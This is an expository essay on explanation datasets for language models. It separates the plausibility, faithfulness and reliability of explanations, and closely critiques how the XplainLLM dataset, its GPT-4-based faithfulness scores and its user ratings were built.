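# What explanation datasets can and cannot verify about language models

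## What explanation datasets are and what is claimed for them

An explanation dataset is a public collection of explanations, each attached to a question and its answer or to part of a model. Researchers in natural language processing use these datasets to train language models and to grade the explanations that models produce. Some researchers claim more for their datasets. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) released *XplainLLM*, which contains 24,204 explanations of the answers that two large language models (LLMs) gave to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They said people can use it to "build trust and verify the reliability of LLM outputs."

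*Explainability in Practice* (2025), a survey of applications across many domains, also states as a shared principle that explainability "underpins system reliability and user acceptance". But an explanation can raise a reader's trust in a model without making the model more reliable. Whether the principle holds for an explanation dataset therefore depends on what the dataset records and what a reader can infer from it.

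### Basic terms

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word of a passage or a missing one. It computes its answers from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can simply read the reason for an answer off those numbers. But people who rely on an answer often want one. In fact-checking, for example, users care how a model arrived at its verdict because this helps them decide whether and how to rely on it (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

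A post-hoc explanation is an account of an answer, produced after the answer by the model itself, another model, a person or an algorithm. A self-explanation is an account written by the same model that gave the answer. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) represents this process as a query q, followed by a series of steps C = (c₁, c₂, …, c_T) and then an answer a. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) counts chains of thought among self-explanations. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, however, a chain of thought can influence the answer, because its steps are part of the text from which the model computes that answer.

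Plausibility is how convincing or reasonable an explanation seems to a reader, and faithfulness is how accurately it reports what produced the model's answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that researchers should define and test the two separately, because many papers conflated them or did not specify which one they were measuring. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates faithfulness with a model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' profiles differ only in age, but the model gives a different answer for each, so age affected the answer and a faithful explanation should mention it. An explanation that listed only the patient's cholesterol and chest pain might seem plausible to a cardiologist but would be unfaithful.

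Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can cause practical harm. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because legal consequences depend on it. Sun adds a further quality, utility, which is whether an explanation helps its user achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions.

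### Forms and uses

In *Teach Me to Explain*, Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) reviewed 65 explanation datasets, which ranged in size from fewer than a hundred examples to about 569,000. They sorted the explanations into highlights, free text and structured explanations.

A highlight marks the words of the input that explain a label. In one example, a film review labelled "negative" calls the film "extraordinarily horrendous" and declines to "waste any more words on it". Highlighting "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient, because those words alone justify the label. But the highlight is not comprehensive, because the unmarked words still reveal the reviewer's opinion. A comprehensive highlight would also include the refusal to waste words.

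Free-text explanations can include knowledge that is not in the input. In the dataset e-SNLI, each pair of sentences is labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. In one pair, a race dog runs on a track in the first sentence and around his yard in the second. The label is "contradiction", and the explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard."

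Structured explanations are also written in ordinary language, but their writers have to follow a set form. In the WorldTree datasets, the explanation for each elementary-school science question is a chain of single-sentence facts, 6.3 on average, linked by the words they share. For example, the chain for a question about whether a nail conducts electricity might be "a nail is made of iron", "iron is a metal" and "metals conduct electricity".

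Wiegreffe and Marasović list three uses for explanations, one of which is as extra training data to help a model do its task better. For example, the MovieReviews dataset marks the passages that justify the verdict in 1,800 film reviews, so a model in training receives both the label and the words that support it.

Explanations can also be used to train models to explain themselves, which was the purpose of e-SNLI. *ThinknCheck* (2026) is a recent example that trains a compact model to check claims against documents. Its developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step reasoning and a yes-or-no verdict for 30,400 pairs of documents and claims. They kept the 24,100 cases in which the verdict matched the dataset's existing label. This filter checked only the verdicts, but the developers also read 100 random samples and judged the reasoning accurate.

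The remaining use of explanation datasets is to grade explanation methods. Researchers compare the words an explanation method picks out with the words people marked, and count greater overlap as greater plausibility. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for testing explanation methods, includes human highlights for film reviews, social media posts that may contain hate speech, and the sentence pairs of e-SNLI.

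Wiegreffe and Marasović begin from the view that interpreting models is crucial for their reliability and trustworthiness, but the listed uses of explanation datasets do not include verifying a particular model's answers. The datasets in their review contain justifications for the true label, which are the same whatever a model answers.

### Whose reasons a dataset records

ExNLP Datasets, the website that accompanies the review and accepts new entries from the community, still groups datasets by form. Contributors have to supply details such as the task, collection method, number of annotators and language, but there is no entry for the model, if any, whose behaviour the explanations are about. Anyone who wants to verify a model needs that information, because two free-text explanations can read alike but be about different things.

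Most of the older datasets, including e-SNLI, CoS-E and ECQA, record a person's reasons for the correct label. CoS-E and ECQA explain the answers to the same set of commonsense questions that XplainLLM uses. People wrote or marked the explanations in over 90% of the datasets in the 2021 review, often for labels that somebody else had assigned. These explanations vary in quality. They can help a reader see why an answer is right, but they contain no information about how any model reached it. Training a model to imitate them doesn't automatically change this. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such training is meant to produce plausible explanations and doesn't guarantee faithful ones.

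Other datasets contain a model's own account of its answers. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes one of these, s1K-1.1, as 1,000 challenging mathematics problems with reasoning written by Google's Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. Mayne and colleagues collected self-explanations from 18 models on questions about health, business and ethics. Each account is about the model that wrote it, so if a developer trains a second model on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the dataset does not show the second model's reasons for its answers.

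XplainLLM uses versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to explain answers given by Llama-3-8B and RoBERTa-large. The explanations are written around concepts that a separate network selected. In a table comparing their dataset with earlier ones, Chen and colleagues include a column headed "Model Match?", for agreement with the model's reasoning. XplainLLM has a tick in this column, while CoS-E and ECQA have crosses. The crosses are fair because those two datasets were not meant to describe a model. The tick reflects what XplainLLM is meant to achieve, and separate evidence is needed to show that its explanations match the models' reasoning.

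A third party can also be an algorithm. Many highlighting methods score each word or word fragment of the input by its estimated importance to the model's answer. Sun describes several ways to compute these scores. The simplest is to delete or replace one word or fragment at a time and measure how much the model's output changes.

Some collections describe the internal parts of a model rather than individual answers. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* came with GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, or small computing units, in the older model GPT-2. Most of the descriptions scored poorly on OpenAI's own test. Neuronpedia, an open platform for research on model internals, now covers 8.6 million neurons in ten models. A description such as "responds to names of cities" summarises what a neuron does across many texts, so explaining why a model gave a particular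 answer takes further work.

The last kind contains labels for whether an account is faithful. Shen and colleagues built FINE-CoT, a set of over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, and two specialists in model reasoning marked each chain as faithful or unfaithful. The specialists could not observe the models' internal reasoning, so they relied on signs in the text, such as a skipped step or an argument that seems to work backwards from its conclusion. The labels are judgements whose value depends on how well such signs match what happened inside the model.

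### Three separate propositions

The phrase "verify the reliability of LLM outputs" could refer to any of three propositions, which need different evidence.

- **The answer is correct.** Output correctness is a relation between one answer and the world. An answer key or a medical test can settle it, and nobody needs to know how the model works.
- **The explanation reports what produced the answer.** This is faithfulness, a relation between an explanation and a model. It can hold when the answer is wrong.
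- **The model will be reliable on new inputs.** Reliability is a rate: how often a model is right, or behaves as required, on a stated kind of input. A single answer, however well explained, is one observation towards it.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic asks a language model whether a 63-year-old man has heart disease. The model answers yes and gives an explanation.

Suppose first that the man has heart disease and the explanation points to his chest pain during exercise, but the model answers yes for every patient over 60 and no for everyone else. The answer is correct and a doctor would find the explanation sensible, but the explanation is unfaithful because the chest pain played no part in the answer. The model will miss the disease in younger patients and diagnose it in healthy older ones.

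In another case, the crude model is the same but the man is healthy, and the explanation reads "because he is over 60". The explanation is faithful, since his age is what produced the answer. Only faithfulness holds, because the answer is wrong and the model is as unreliable as before. Faithfulness is still useful here because a doctor who reads the explanation can immediately see that the model's rule is bad.

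The final case has a much better model, which is right for 97 of every 100 patients the clinic sees but wrong about this man. It answers yes because of an odd reading on his heart trace, but the explanation cites his cholesterol, which had no effect on the answer. The model is still reliable for this clinic's patients, even though both its answer and its explanation are wrong here.

Correct answers and faithful reasoning don't always go together in data from actual models either. In FINE-CoT, specialists marked the chain of thought as unfaithful for 185 of the 790 correct answers, nearly a quarter, and as faithful for 189 of the 393 wrong answers, almost half. (Shen and colleagues put everything outside the correct and faithful group at "nearly 40%" of the total, but their counts make it 49%.) The exact proportions are uncertain because the labels are based on signs in the text.

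The gap between a correct answer and a reliable model is easier to measure. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on artificial school mathematics problems that take up to 15 operations to solve. Its accuracy rounded to 100.0% on new problems of that length but was 58.0% on problems with 23 operations. Someone who had seen only the correct answers and tidy derivations for the shorter problems would have had no warning of the drop.

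Because the problems are artificial, a program can check each step of the model's written reasoning. On the problems with 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid derivation. This kind of validity also differs from faithfulness. A model may have followed the faulty steps it wrote down, or it may have found the answer another way and written a flawless derivation beside it. Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments do not measure which happened.

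## XplainLLM: how one dataset was built and what each step shows

GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 writes the explanations in XplainLLM, so whether an explanation describes the reasoning of the model being explained depends on what information about that model the writer receives. This section therefore goes through the steps Chen and colleagues took to build the dataset, in order.

### From a question to a prediction

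The questions come from CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of about 12,000 questions on everyday knowledge, each with five options. One question is what parents tell a child to do on the weekend, and the options are to study, begin school, go out to play, row a boat or clean a room.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two language models, which means they trained them further, using only the benchmark's training questions. Llama-3-8B, from Meta, has about eight billion learned numbers and writes text word by word. RoBERTa-large, from 2019, is much smaller and predicts missing words. The dataset has 24,204 explanations, which would match one per model for each of 12,102 questions.

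Each record includes the correct answer and the model's prediction, so a user can check whether the prediction was right without reading the explanation. But many records are for training questions, whose correct answers the models had already seen, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on new questions.

The concepts come from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph that connects everyday concepts with labelled links. For example, "used for" links "glasses" to "reading". The pipeline uses a version with 799,273 concepts. For each question, it collects the concepts within two links of the words in the question and its options. The language model encodes each concept together with the question and options, and a small network turns the encoding into a relevance score between 0 and 1. The pipeline keeps the 200 highest-scoring concepts in the graph.

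A high relevance score indicates that a concept fits the question. It doesn't measure the concept's effect on the answer, because the pipeline computes the score before the model answers. The graph also limits which reasons can appear later. If a model chose an option because of its position in the list, or because a phrase was common in the training data, no ConceptNet entry could express that.

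Next, a graph attention network passes information along the links. In each of five rounds, every concept updates its description by mixing in the descriptions of its neighbours. The network decides how much weight concept i gives to its neighbour j:

α_ij = exp(a(h_i, h_j)) / Σ_l exp(a(h_i, h_l))

Here h_i and h_j are the lists of numbers that describe the two concepts, a is a learned scoring function, and the sum runs over all neighbours l of concept i. The weights on each concept's neighbours therefore add up to one.

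The answer comes from a formula that combines both networks:

P(a | q) ∝ exp(MLP(H_LM, h_K, α_K))

In this formula, a is an answer option and P(a | q) is its probability given the question q. H_LM is the language model's representation of the text, and h_K and α_K are the concept descriptions and attention weights from the last round. MLP is a small neural network that turns H_LM, h_K and α_K into a score for the option.

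### Which system gave the answer

In this formula, the prediction comes from a combined system, of which the language model is one part, although Chen and colleagues present the explanations as being about Llama-3-8B and RoBERTa-large.

*LMExplainer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and used the same formula. In its tests, RoBERTa-large alone answered 70.19% of the questions correctly, while the joined system answered 77.31% correctly. The two must therefore have given different answers to at least 7% of the questions. For those questions, an explanation of the joined system's answer explains an answer that RoBERTa-large alone did not give.

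The older Llama-2-7B scored 78.24% alone and 77.36% when joined to the graph. The graph may have changed many answers, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out, or the system may have mostly ignored it. If the system mostly ignored the graph, the concepts would have had little to do with the answers, but the network would still have ranked them because it always distributes its attention somewhere. Chen and colleagues do not report Llama-3-8B's accuracy with and without the graph.

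The descriptions of the experiments sometimes fail to distinguish the language model from the joined system. The user study in *LMExplainer* gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy as 77.97%, but the paper's results list this as the joined system's score on the development questions, and RoBERTa-large alone scored 74.28%. The prompt for the explanation writer more exactly describes the system as "a LM augmented with a graph attention network". The explanations are at least about the right system for someone who uses the joined system, but not for someone who uses Llama-3-8B on its own.

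### Attention weights as reasons

Chen and colleagues call the concepts with the highest attention weights "reason-elements". Each record lists 50 of them in order, and the top few go to the explanation writer. The formula gives weights for pairs of concepts, but neither paper specifies how the team turned these into a ranking of single concepts. More fundamentally, researchers have debated since 2019 whether a high attention weight makes something a reason at all.

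Jain and Wallace argued against this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied networks that assign an attention weight to each word of a text before classifying it. These weights often correlated only weakly with two other estimates of a word's importance: how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in the word's representation, and how much it changes when the word is deleted. For many inputs, they also found very different weights that left the prediction nearly the same. If a model would give the same answer while attending to other words, it is hard to claim that it gave the answer because of the words it attended to.

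Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They pointed out that a decision can have more than one valid explanation, so finding alternative weights does not refute the original ones. They also objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the weights for one input at a time and left the rest of the model unchanged, although a model learns its attention together with everything else. In one of their tests, a simpler network that processed each word separately performed better with the learned weights than with weights from a model trained to attend differently, which suggests that the learned weights contained real information about the words. But on some datasets, a model that gave every word equal weight did about as well as the original, so attention could explain little there. They concluded that whether attention explains a decision depends on the model,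 the task and what one means by an explanation.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply supports treating attention as a possible clue that needs testing in each case. XplainLLM adds a difficulty because its attention weights come from the graph network, while the language model's representation enters the answer formula without passing through that network. Even if the weights showed perfectly what the graph network used, they would leave out whatever the language model contributed directly.

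*LMExplainer* cites Jain and Wallace but treats the problem mainly as one of readability. It argues that attention to individual words is too abstract for people to understand and that a graph of concepts makes the reasoning clearer. It also argues that the graph reflects the language model's own preferences and biases, because the model helps choose the 200 concepts. Concepts are easier to read than word fragments, but a readable list can still include concepts that had no influence on the answer, which was Jain and Wallace's concern.

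A direct test would remove the top-ranked concepts, run the system again, and compare the effect with that of removing random ones. Chen and colleagues report no such test. RoBERTa-large's gain in accuracy from the graph is good evidence that the graph as a whole affected the joined system's answers, but it doesn't show which concepts were responsible for any particular answer.

### From concepts to a written explanation

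GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4-turbo then writes the explanation in two parts. For the first, "why-choose", it receives the question, the options, the predicted answer and the top-ranked concepts, with an instruction to explain "why each reason-element supports" the prediction. For the second, "why-not-choose", it receives the "why-choose" text and an instruction to explain why the other options were less likely. The two parts together average about 181 words.

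The instruction is worded as if every concept supports the answer. The writer has no measurement of how much each concept mattered or in which direction, and the prompt doesn't ask whether any are irrelevant. The writer has even less information about the rejected options, since the second part adds nothing new about the system. Chen and colleagues print two complete records, and both show the effects of these limitations.

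In one example, John cares for Lucy but has trouble expressing it, and the question is what Lucy felt he was. The system correctly chose "unfeeling". The top-ranked concepts were "enraged", "delay", "abiogenesis" (the origin of life from non-living matter), "sneerer" and "helpable". The explanation describes these as seeming unrelated at first, then connects "enraged" with strong emotion, "sneerer" with John's apparent lack of passion, and "helpable" with a situation that needs improvement. It doesn't link "delay" or "abiogenesis" to anything specific.

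The other record is for the question about what parents tell a child to do on the weekend. The correct answer is "go out to play", but the system chose "clean room". Its top-ranked concepts were "place_baseball", "asleep", "subway", "ups" and "mentors". According to the explanation, baseball suggests activities that require cleaning up afterwards, the subway could symbolise daily routines, and "ups" might relate to picking things up. Yet baseball fits the correct answer much more naturally. A capable writer can connect almost any word with almost any answer, so the connections GPT found are very weak evidence of how the system made its choice.

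In *LMExplainer*, researchers gave Llama-2-70B, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same question, answer and concepts, and had each model write an explanation. GPT-4 then rated how similar the explanations were, giving scores between 0.75 and 0.85 out of 1. The researchers inferred that the models had mostly acted as "translators" of the reasoning process. But all three had been given the answer, that a person who sits quietly with moving eyes is reading, and any of them could have justified it from general knowledge. To tell which happened, one could give the models random concepts and see whether their explanations remained just as similar.

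Human reviewers then checked all the explanations and sent any with inaccuracies or discrepancies back to GPT for revision. This review can catch an explanation that contradicts the question, names the wrong prediction or is hard to follow. The reviewers could not compare the text with what happened inside the system, because their only record of that was the list of concepts.

### The debugger-score

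Each explanation also has a "debugger-score", which includes marks from 1 to 5 for faithfulness, completeness and accuracy. To produce these marks, Chen and colleagues give GPT-4-turbo the question, the options, the prediction, the concepts and the explanation. They prompt it to act as an expert in debugging language models and to compare the explanation with the reasoning of an imagined "perfect" model. They also advise it not to be too strict.

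GPT-4-turbo assigns the debugger-score without access to the weights or activations of the system it is evaluating, and without running that system on any input. Chen and colleagues say that OpenAI's work on explaining neurons inspired the score. But OpenAI had GPT-4 predict a neuron's activity from a description of the neuron, then compared the predictions with the measured activity. The debugger-score isn't checked against any such measurement, so it is GPT-4-turbo's rating of whether a text sounds like a faithful account.

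The printed examples show how this can go wrong. The explanation for "unfeeling" received 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, and the one for "clean room" received 1. In comments that appear only in *LMExplainer*, GPT-4-turbo criticises the "clean room" explanation for "attributing abstract thought where only statistical patterns apply". The same criticism fits the "unfeeling" explanation, which refers to the model's "understanding" of definitions and draws similar connections from unrelated words. The most obvious difference is that one answer was right and the other was wrong, and GPT-4-turbo can usually work out the right answer to an everyday question by itself.

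Across a larger set, the average faithfulness score was 0.74 for correct predictions and 0.66 for incorrect ones, or roughly 3.7 and 3.3 on the original scale. This gap is much smaller than in the two examples, so the score doesn't just measure whether the prediction was correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations of wrong answers "often reflect less reasonable reasoning". That may be true, but an accurate report of bad reasoning should still score highly for faithfulness. Without an independent measure, we can't tell whether the explanations of wrong answers are less faithful or GPT-4-turbo marks them down for supporting a wrong answer.

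An earlier version of the score made this confusion easier. The prompt in *LMExplainer* defined the lowest score as equivalent to a model with 0% accuracy and the highest as equivalent to one with 100%. In a sample of 20, a threshold of 3 separated correct from incorrect predictions perfectly, and *LMExplainer* presented this as a way for users to decide when to trust a prediction. The scores may have separated them simply because GPT-4-turbo knew the answers. Asking it to judge the same predictions without the explanations would have shown whether the explanations added anything. The perfect separation also doesn't seem to carry over to XplainLLM, where explanations of wrong answers average above 3, although the newer prompt is more lenient.

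### The user ratings

Chen and colleagues also asked three experts in natural language processing and 50 crowdworkers to judge 20 randomly selected explanations. The raters used a three-point scale to show how far they agreed with seven statements, such as "I trust this explanation of how the AI model works." With ratings rescaled to a maximum of 1, the experts gave an average of 0.91 for overall quality and the crowdworkers 0.85. One expert said that even when a prediction was wrong, "the underlying reasoning remains transparent and comprehensible".

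The crowdworkers rated explanations of correct answers higher than explanations of incorrect ones. The averages were 0.91 and 0.74 in a passage of the paper that discusses overall quality and understandability together, and 0.87 and 0.64 for perceived accuracy. To rate accuracy, the crowdworkers judged whether the explanation reflected the model's decision-making, which they could not observe. They could see the question, the options and the prediction, so they could notice when an answer was wrong. Their ratings are evidence that people found most of the explanations clear and convincing, and hence plausible.

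Trust and understandability had a correlation of 0.71, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that clearer explanations increase people's trust in the model's outputs. Some of the correlation may come from the wording of the questionnaire, however. For both the statement about understanding and the statement about trust, "disagree" is described as meaning that the explanation is unclear or has overly complex terms or convoluted sentences. A crowdworker who followed the instructions and found an explanation confusing would have had to give it a low mark for both.

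The ratings may also cover only part of the dataset. *LMExplainer* contains an identical table of scores, for explanations that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote about answers from the system with RoBERTa-large. If these are the same ratings, they include no explanations of Llama-3-8B's answers, which would be half the dataset, and none written by GPT-4.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also rated the explanations. Chen and colleagues treat the models' rough agreement with the experts as further support, but an example in *LMExplainer* suggests caution. The question asked what might happen if someone sets a cup on a table carelessly, and the system answered "spillage". The concepts included "cold day" and "written document". Both raters wrote that several concepts seemed irrelevant, yet they gave the explanation full marks on all seven statements, including the one about accuracy. GPT-4 justified this partly by saying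 that the explanation "aligns with common sense".

### Using the explanations to prompt other models

Chen and colleagues also propose using XplainLLM to improve models that are not in it, including private ones such as GPT-4. For each new question, their method finds the most similar questions in the dataset, selects the explanations with the highest debugger-scores, and puts them into the prompt as examples. The model needs no further training.

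Chen and colleagues tested five models with and without examples in the prompt, using 20 XplainLLM questions chosen because they tend to make models hallucinate, or produce unsupported statements. All five models answered more questions correctly with the examples. The largest gain was 20%, which is four questions if the figure means percentage points. GPT-4-turbo's faithfulness score rose from 0.73 to 0.81, but the scores of Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that these two models handle many examples poorly, and both did slightly better with two examples than with five.

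| Model | Faithfulness score without examples | With five examples | With two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.73 | 0.81 | not reported |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.79 | not reported |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.74 | 0.75 | not reported |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

With only 20 questions, the smaller changes could easily be noise. The larger ones are hard to interpret because GPT-4-turbo's marks helped to select the examples, and it then marked the results. A model that imitated the examples would tend to write in a style that GPT-4-turbo had already marked highly. The largest gain was for GPT-4-turbo itself, which was marking its own explanations. Because the test questions came from the dataset, the search could also have returned the same question with its answer unless the team excluded it, which they don't mention doing.

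In one printed comparison, GPT-4-turbo was asked where one buys tickets at a ticket booth for games. It chose "amusement park" without the examples and the correct answer, "fairgrounds", with them. Its explanation for the correct answer listed "reasoning elements" such as "entertainment_venues" and "ticket_purchases". GPT-4-turbo generated this list itself, in the format of the examples. The elements resemble the concepts in XplainLLM, but the method does not run a graph network on GPT-4-turbo.

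The rise in accuracy is a more useful result, but it isn't evidence of faithfulness either. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) tested explanations as examples in prompts across six benchmarks and four models. Adding explanations often improved accuracy on classification tasks, and some of the most helpful ones came from a separate language model that was given only the question and the correct answer. Those explanations didn't describe the reasoning of the model that used them.

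Dhaini and colleagues also selected the explanations that scored highest for faithfulness from those that models had written for themselves. The average benefit was small, and accuracy fell for some tasks and models. The two faithfulness measures often disagreed about which explanations to choose. When they replaced explanations with ones from other questions, the prompts were partly robust to the change. Matching an explanation to its question therefore seems to help, but we can't tell from a gain in accuracy whether the explanation accurately describes anyone's reasoning.

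### Stated limitations, availability and later use

Explanations that a model writes about itself can contain invented reasons, and most people find attention to individual words difficult to interpret. To address these problems, Chen and colleagues use concepts from an established knowledge graph, which they argue keep an explanation tied to a source other than the writer's imagination. The concepts do constrain which words appear in the explanation, as "abiogenesis" and "subway" show, but they constrain the argument built around those words much less.

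XplainLLM states one limitation, which is that errors in the knowledge graph could affect the explanations. It also warns that the graph may contain biases, that incorrect knowledge could mislead users, and that people might rely too heavily on the debugger-score. It adds that the method would need a specialised graph for medicine or law. These warnings mostly concern the quality of the knowledge. They do not address whether the explanations are about the language model or the joined system, or whether attention identifies the concepts that mattered.

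Outside researchers would need the data to investigate either point. Chen and colleagues say the dataset and code are public under the MIT license, which permits almost any use, and link to a project page. On 25 May 2026, that page was still marked as under construction, and its text included an abstract and a citation but no download link. Copies may exist elsewhere, such as in a code repository.

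Later researchers have mentioned the dataset without testing it. *LExT* (Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues, 2025) summarises it in one sentence of its review of earlier work, and evaluates its own measure of trustworthy explanations on two medical datasets. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), a survey, lists XplainLLM among eight benchmark datasets. It says the records combine questions with "triplets", each made up of two concepts and the link between them, and that these ensure transparency. The record format that Chen and colleagues printed has no triplets, only lists of separate words and phrases. The survey also states that training a language model on XplainLLM "enhances transparency and reliability", but it cites no experiment that measured either after such training.

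## Plausibility: what ratings of explanations measure

People's high ratings of XplainLLM's explanations reflect plausibility. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate an explanation or by comparing it with one a person gave for the same question. In *WT5?!* (2020), for example, crowdworkers saw an input, a predicted label and an explanation, and decided whether the explanation supported the label. They could do this without knowing anything about the model.

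A model can produce an explanation that people like, or that resembles theirs, without having reasoned well. Inferring good reasoning from such an explanation requires three assumptions, each of which can be wrong: that people's explanations of correct answers give good reasons, that explanations people like or that resemble theirs therefore give good reasons too, and that a model that produces such an explanation must have used those reasons.

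### How people wrote the reference explanations

For *e-SNLI* (Camburu et al., 2018), 6,325 crowdworkers explained the labels of about 570,000 sentence pairs. The workers saw the correct label for each pair, highlighted the words they considered essential and wrote an explanation that reused at least half of those words. Software blocked very short entries and copies of either sentence, but many workers filled in templates such as "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]". The team listed 56 templates and had workers rewrite the 11% of explanations that resembled them.

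After these checks, Camburu and colleagues estimated an error rate of 9.6%. The rate was almost 20% for pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, where workers often just repeated the second sentence. Later research found that the explanations still largely follow 28 templates. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that following a template isn't always a defect, since a form such as "X is another form of Y" can be a natural way to explain why one sentence implies another.

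CoS-E has fewer controls. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, showed workers a question with the correct option and asked, "Why is the predicted output the most appropriate answer?" The "predicted output" came from the answer key, not from a model. One worker explained each question. The dataset's two versions cover 8,560 and 10,962 questions. The team removed formulaic explanations, but "rivers flow trough valleys" still appears as the explanation for 529 questions, probably because one worker kept pasting it.

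*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) reports that people often found GPT-3's explanations as good as or better than those in CoS-E. Many CoS-E explanations are ungrammatical, so a model can do well against them just by writing grammatically.

Aggarwal, Mandowara and colleagues introduced ECQA in *Explanations for CommonsenseQA* to explain the same 10,962 questions more fully. Annotators at a private firm saw the correct answer, then wrote facts that support it, facts that rule out the other options, and a paragraph that combines them. The paragraphs average about 50 words, compared with 7 in CoS-E. For a question about where a frisbee in play is likely to be, CoS-E has "A frisbee floats on air." ECQA adds that a frisbee is designed to skim through the air and would be on a roof or in a tree only after play. Judges preferred ECQA overall in 92% of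 comparisons. ECQA's explanations make a better case for the correct answer, but Aggarwal and colleagues say they explain it "in a model oblivious fashion".

### Whether people can give valid explanations

More careful collection can fix typing errors and empty text, but it can't guarantee that people know the reasons for a label. Tan (2022), in *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations*, argues that predicting something takes less understanding than explaining it. Most drivers know that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can explain in detail why. People's reports of their own thinking can also be wrong. A university admissions officer may cite legitimate criteria for a preference that actually depends on race.

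Tan also separates tasks in which a model imitates human judgement from tasks in which the label comes from the outside world, such as predicting whether a message will become popular or a medical treatment will work. In the second kind, people may not know the answer, let alone the reason for it. This is less of a problem for e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA, where most people can recognise the correct answer. But even there, Tan argues, people leave out steps that seem obvious. For example, one e-SNLI explanation for why some men are attending a festival reads "The men are attending the festival."

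The instructions given to annotators matter too. One team asked people to highlight the most important words that would tell someone to see a film, while another asked for all words that reflect the sentiment. A model's highlights could match one set of answers and not the other, so a low match may be due to the instructions.

### Agreement with people and influence on the model

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with human highlights and proposed separate measures of agreement and faithfulness. One measure of agreement is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the method's chosen words that people also marked) and recall (the share of people's marked words that the method found). The measures of faithfulness don't use the human highlights at all:

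comprehensiveness = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Here x is the whole input, r is the set of words the method chose, and x∖r is the input without them. The label j is the model's original prediction, and m(·)_j is the probability the model gives to that label. If the chosen words mattered, removing them should lower the probability a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. If they were enough for the prediction, keeping only them should change the probability little, so sufficiency should be close to zero.

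Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative. People marked four words in the review, and a highlighting method chose three, including two that people had marked. Precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4 and F1 is 0.57. If the probability is 0.80 without the three chosen words and 0.50 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40. The method agreed moderately well with people, but the words it chose had little influence on the prediction.

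DeYoung and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure can rank methods differently. The table compares attention weights, random scores and LIME, a method that repeatedly alters the input and fits a simple model to the resulting changes in the output. Agreement is a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a method ranks the words people marked ahead of the other words. Comprehensiveness is averaged over removals of different sizes.

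| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 |
| Film reviews | Random | 0.259 | 0.058 |
| CoS-E | Attention | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| CoS-E | LIME | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| CoS-E | Random | 0.594 | 0.072 |

Within each dataset, all the methods explain the same model. Attention scores matched human highlights more closely than LIME's scores did, but removing LIME's top words affected the model more than removing attention's. On CoS-E, even random scores matched the highlights more closely than LIME's did. LIME has some advantage on a removal test because it works by altering the input, but that doesn't explain why random scores matched human highlights so well.

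Human highlights can also fail these tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) warns that highlights similar to human ones may have poor sufficiency and comprehensiveness for a given model, even though researchers treat human highlights as the standard.

### How a shortcut can match human highlights

A model can score well on both agreement and faithfulness and still reason badly. Camburu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair predicted 67% of the labels correctly, because some words are associated with particular labels. For example, "old" and "friends" often appear in the second sentence of neutral pairs, in which the first sentence neither implies nor contradicts the second. The e-SNLI instructions also allowed workers to highlight only the second sentence of neutral pairs.

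In a hypothetical pair, the first sentence is "Two women are talking on a bench" and the second is "Two old friends are talking on a bench." A worker highlights "old friends" because the first sentence doesn't mention age or friendship. A model ignores the first sentence and answers "neutral" because it has learned to associate those two words with that label. A highlighting method correctly identifies "old friends" as the words the model used, which match the worker's highlight, so F1 is 1. If the probability of "neutral" is 0.90 for the whole pair, 0.35 without the two words and 0.85 with only them, comprehensiveness is 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05, both good scores.

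If we change the first sentence to "Two old friends are talking on a bench", it implies the second, but the model still answers "neutral". The highlights correctly identified the words that mattered, but they could not show that only the worker had compared the two sentences.

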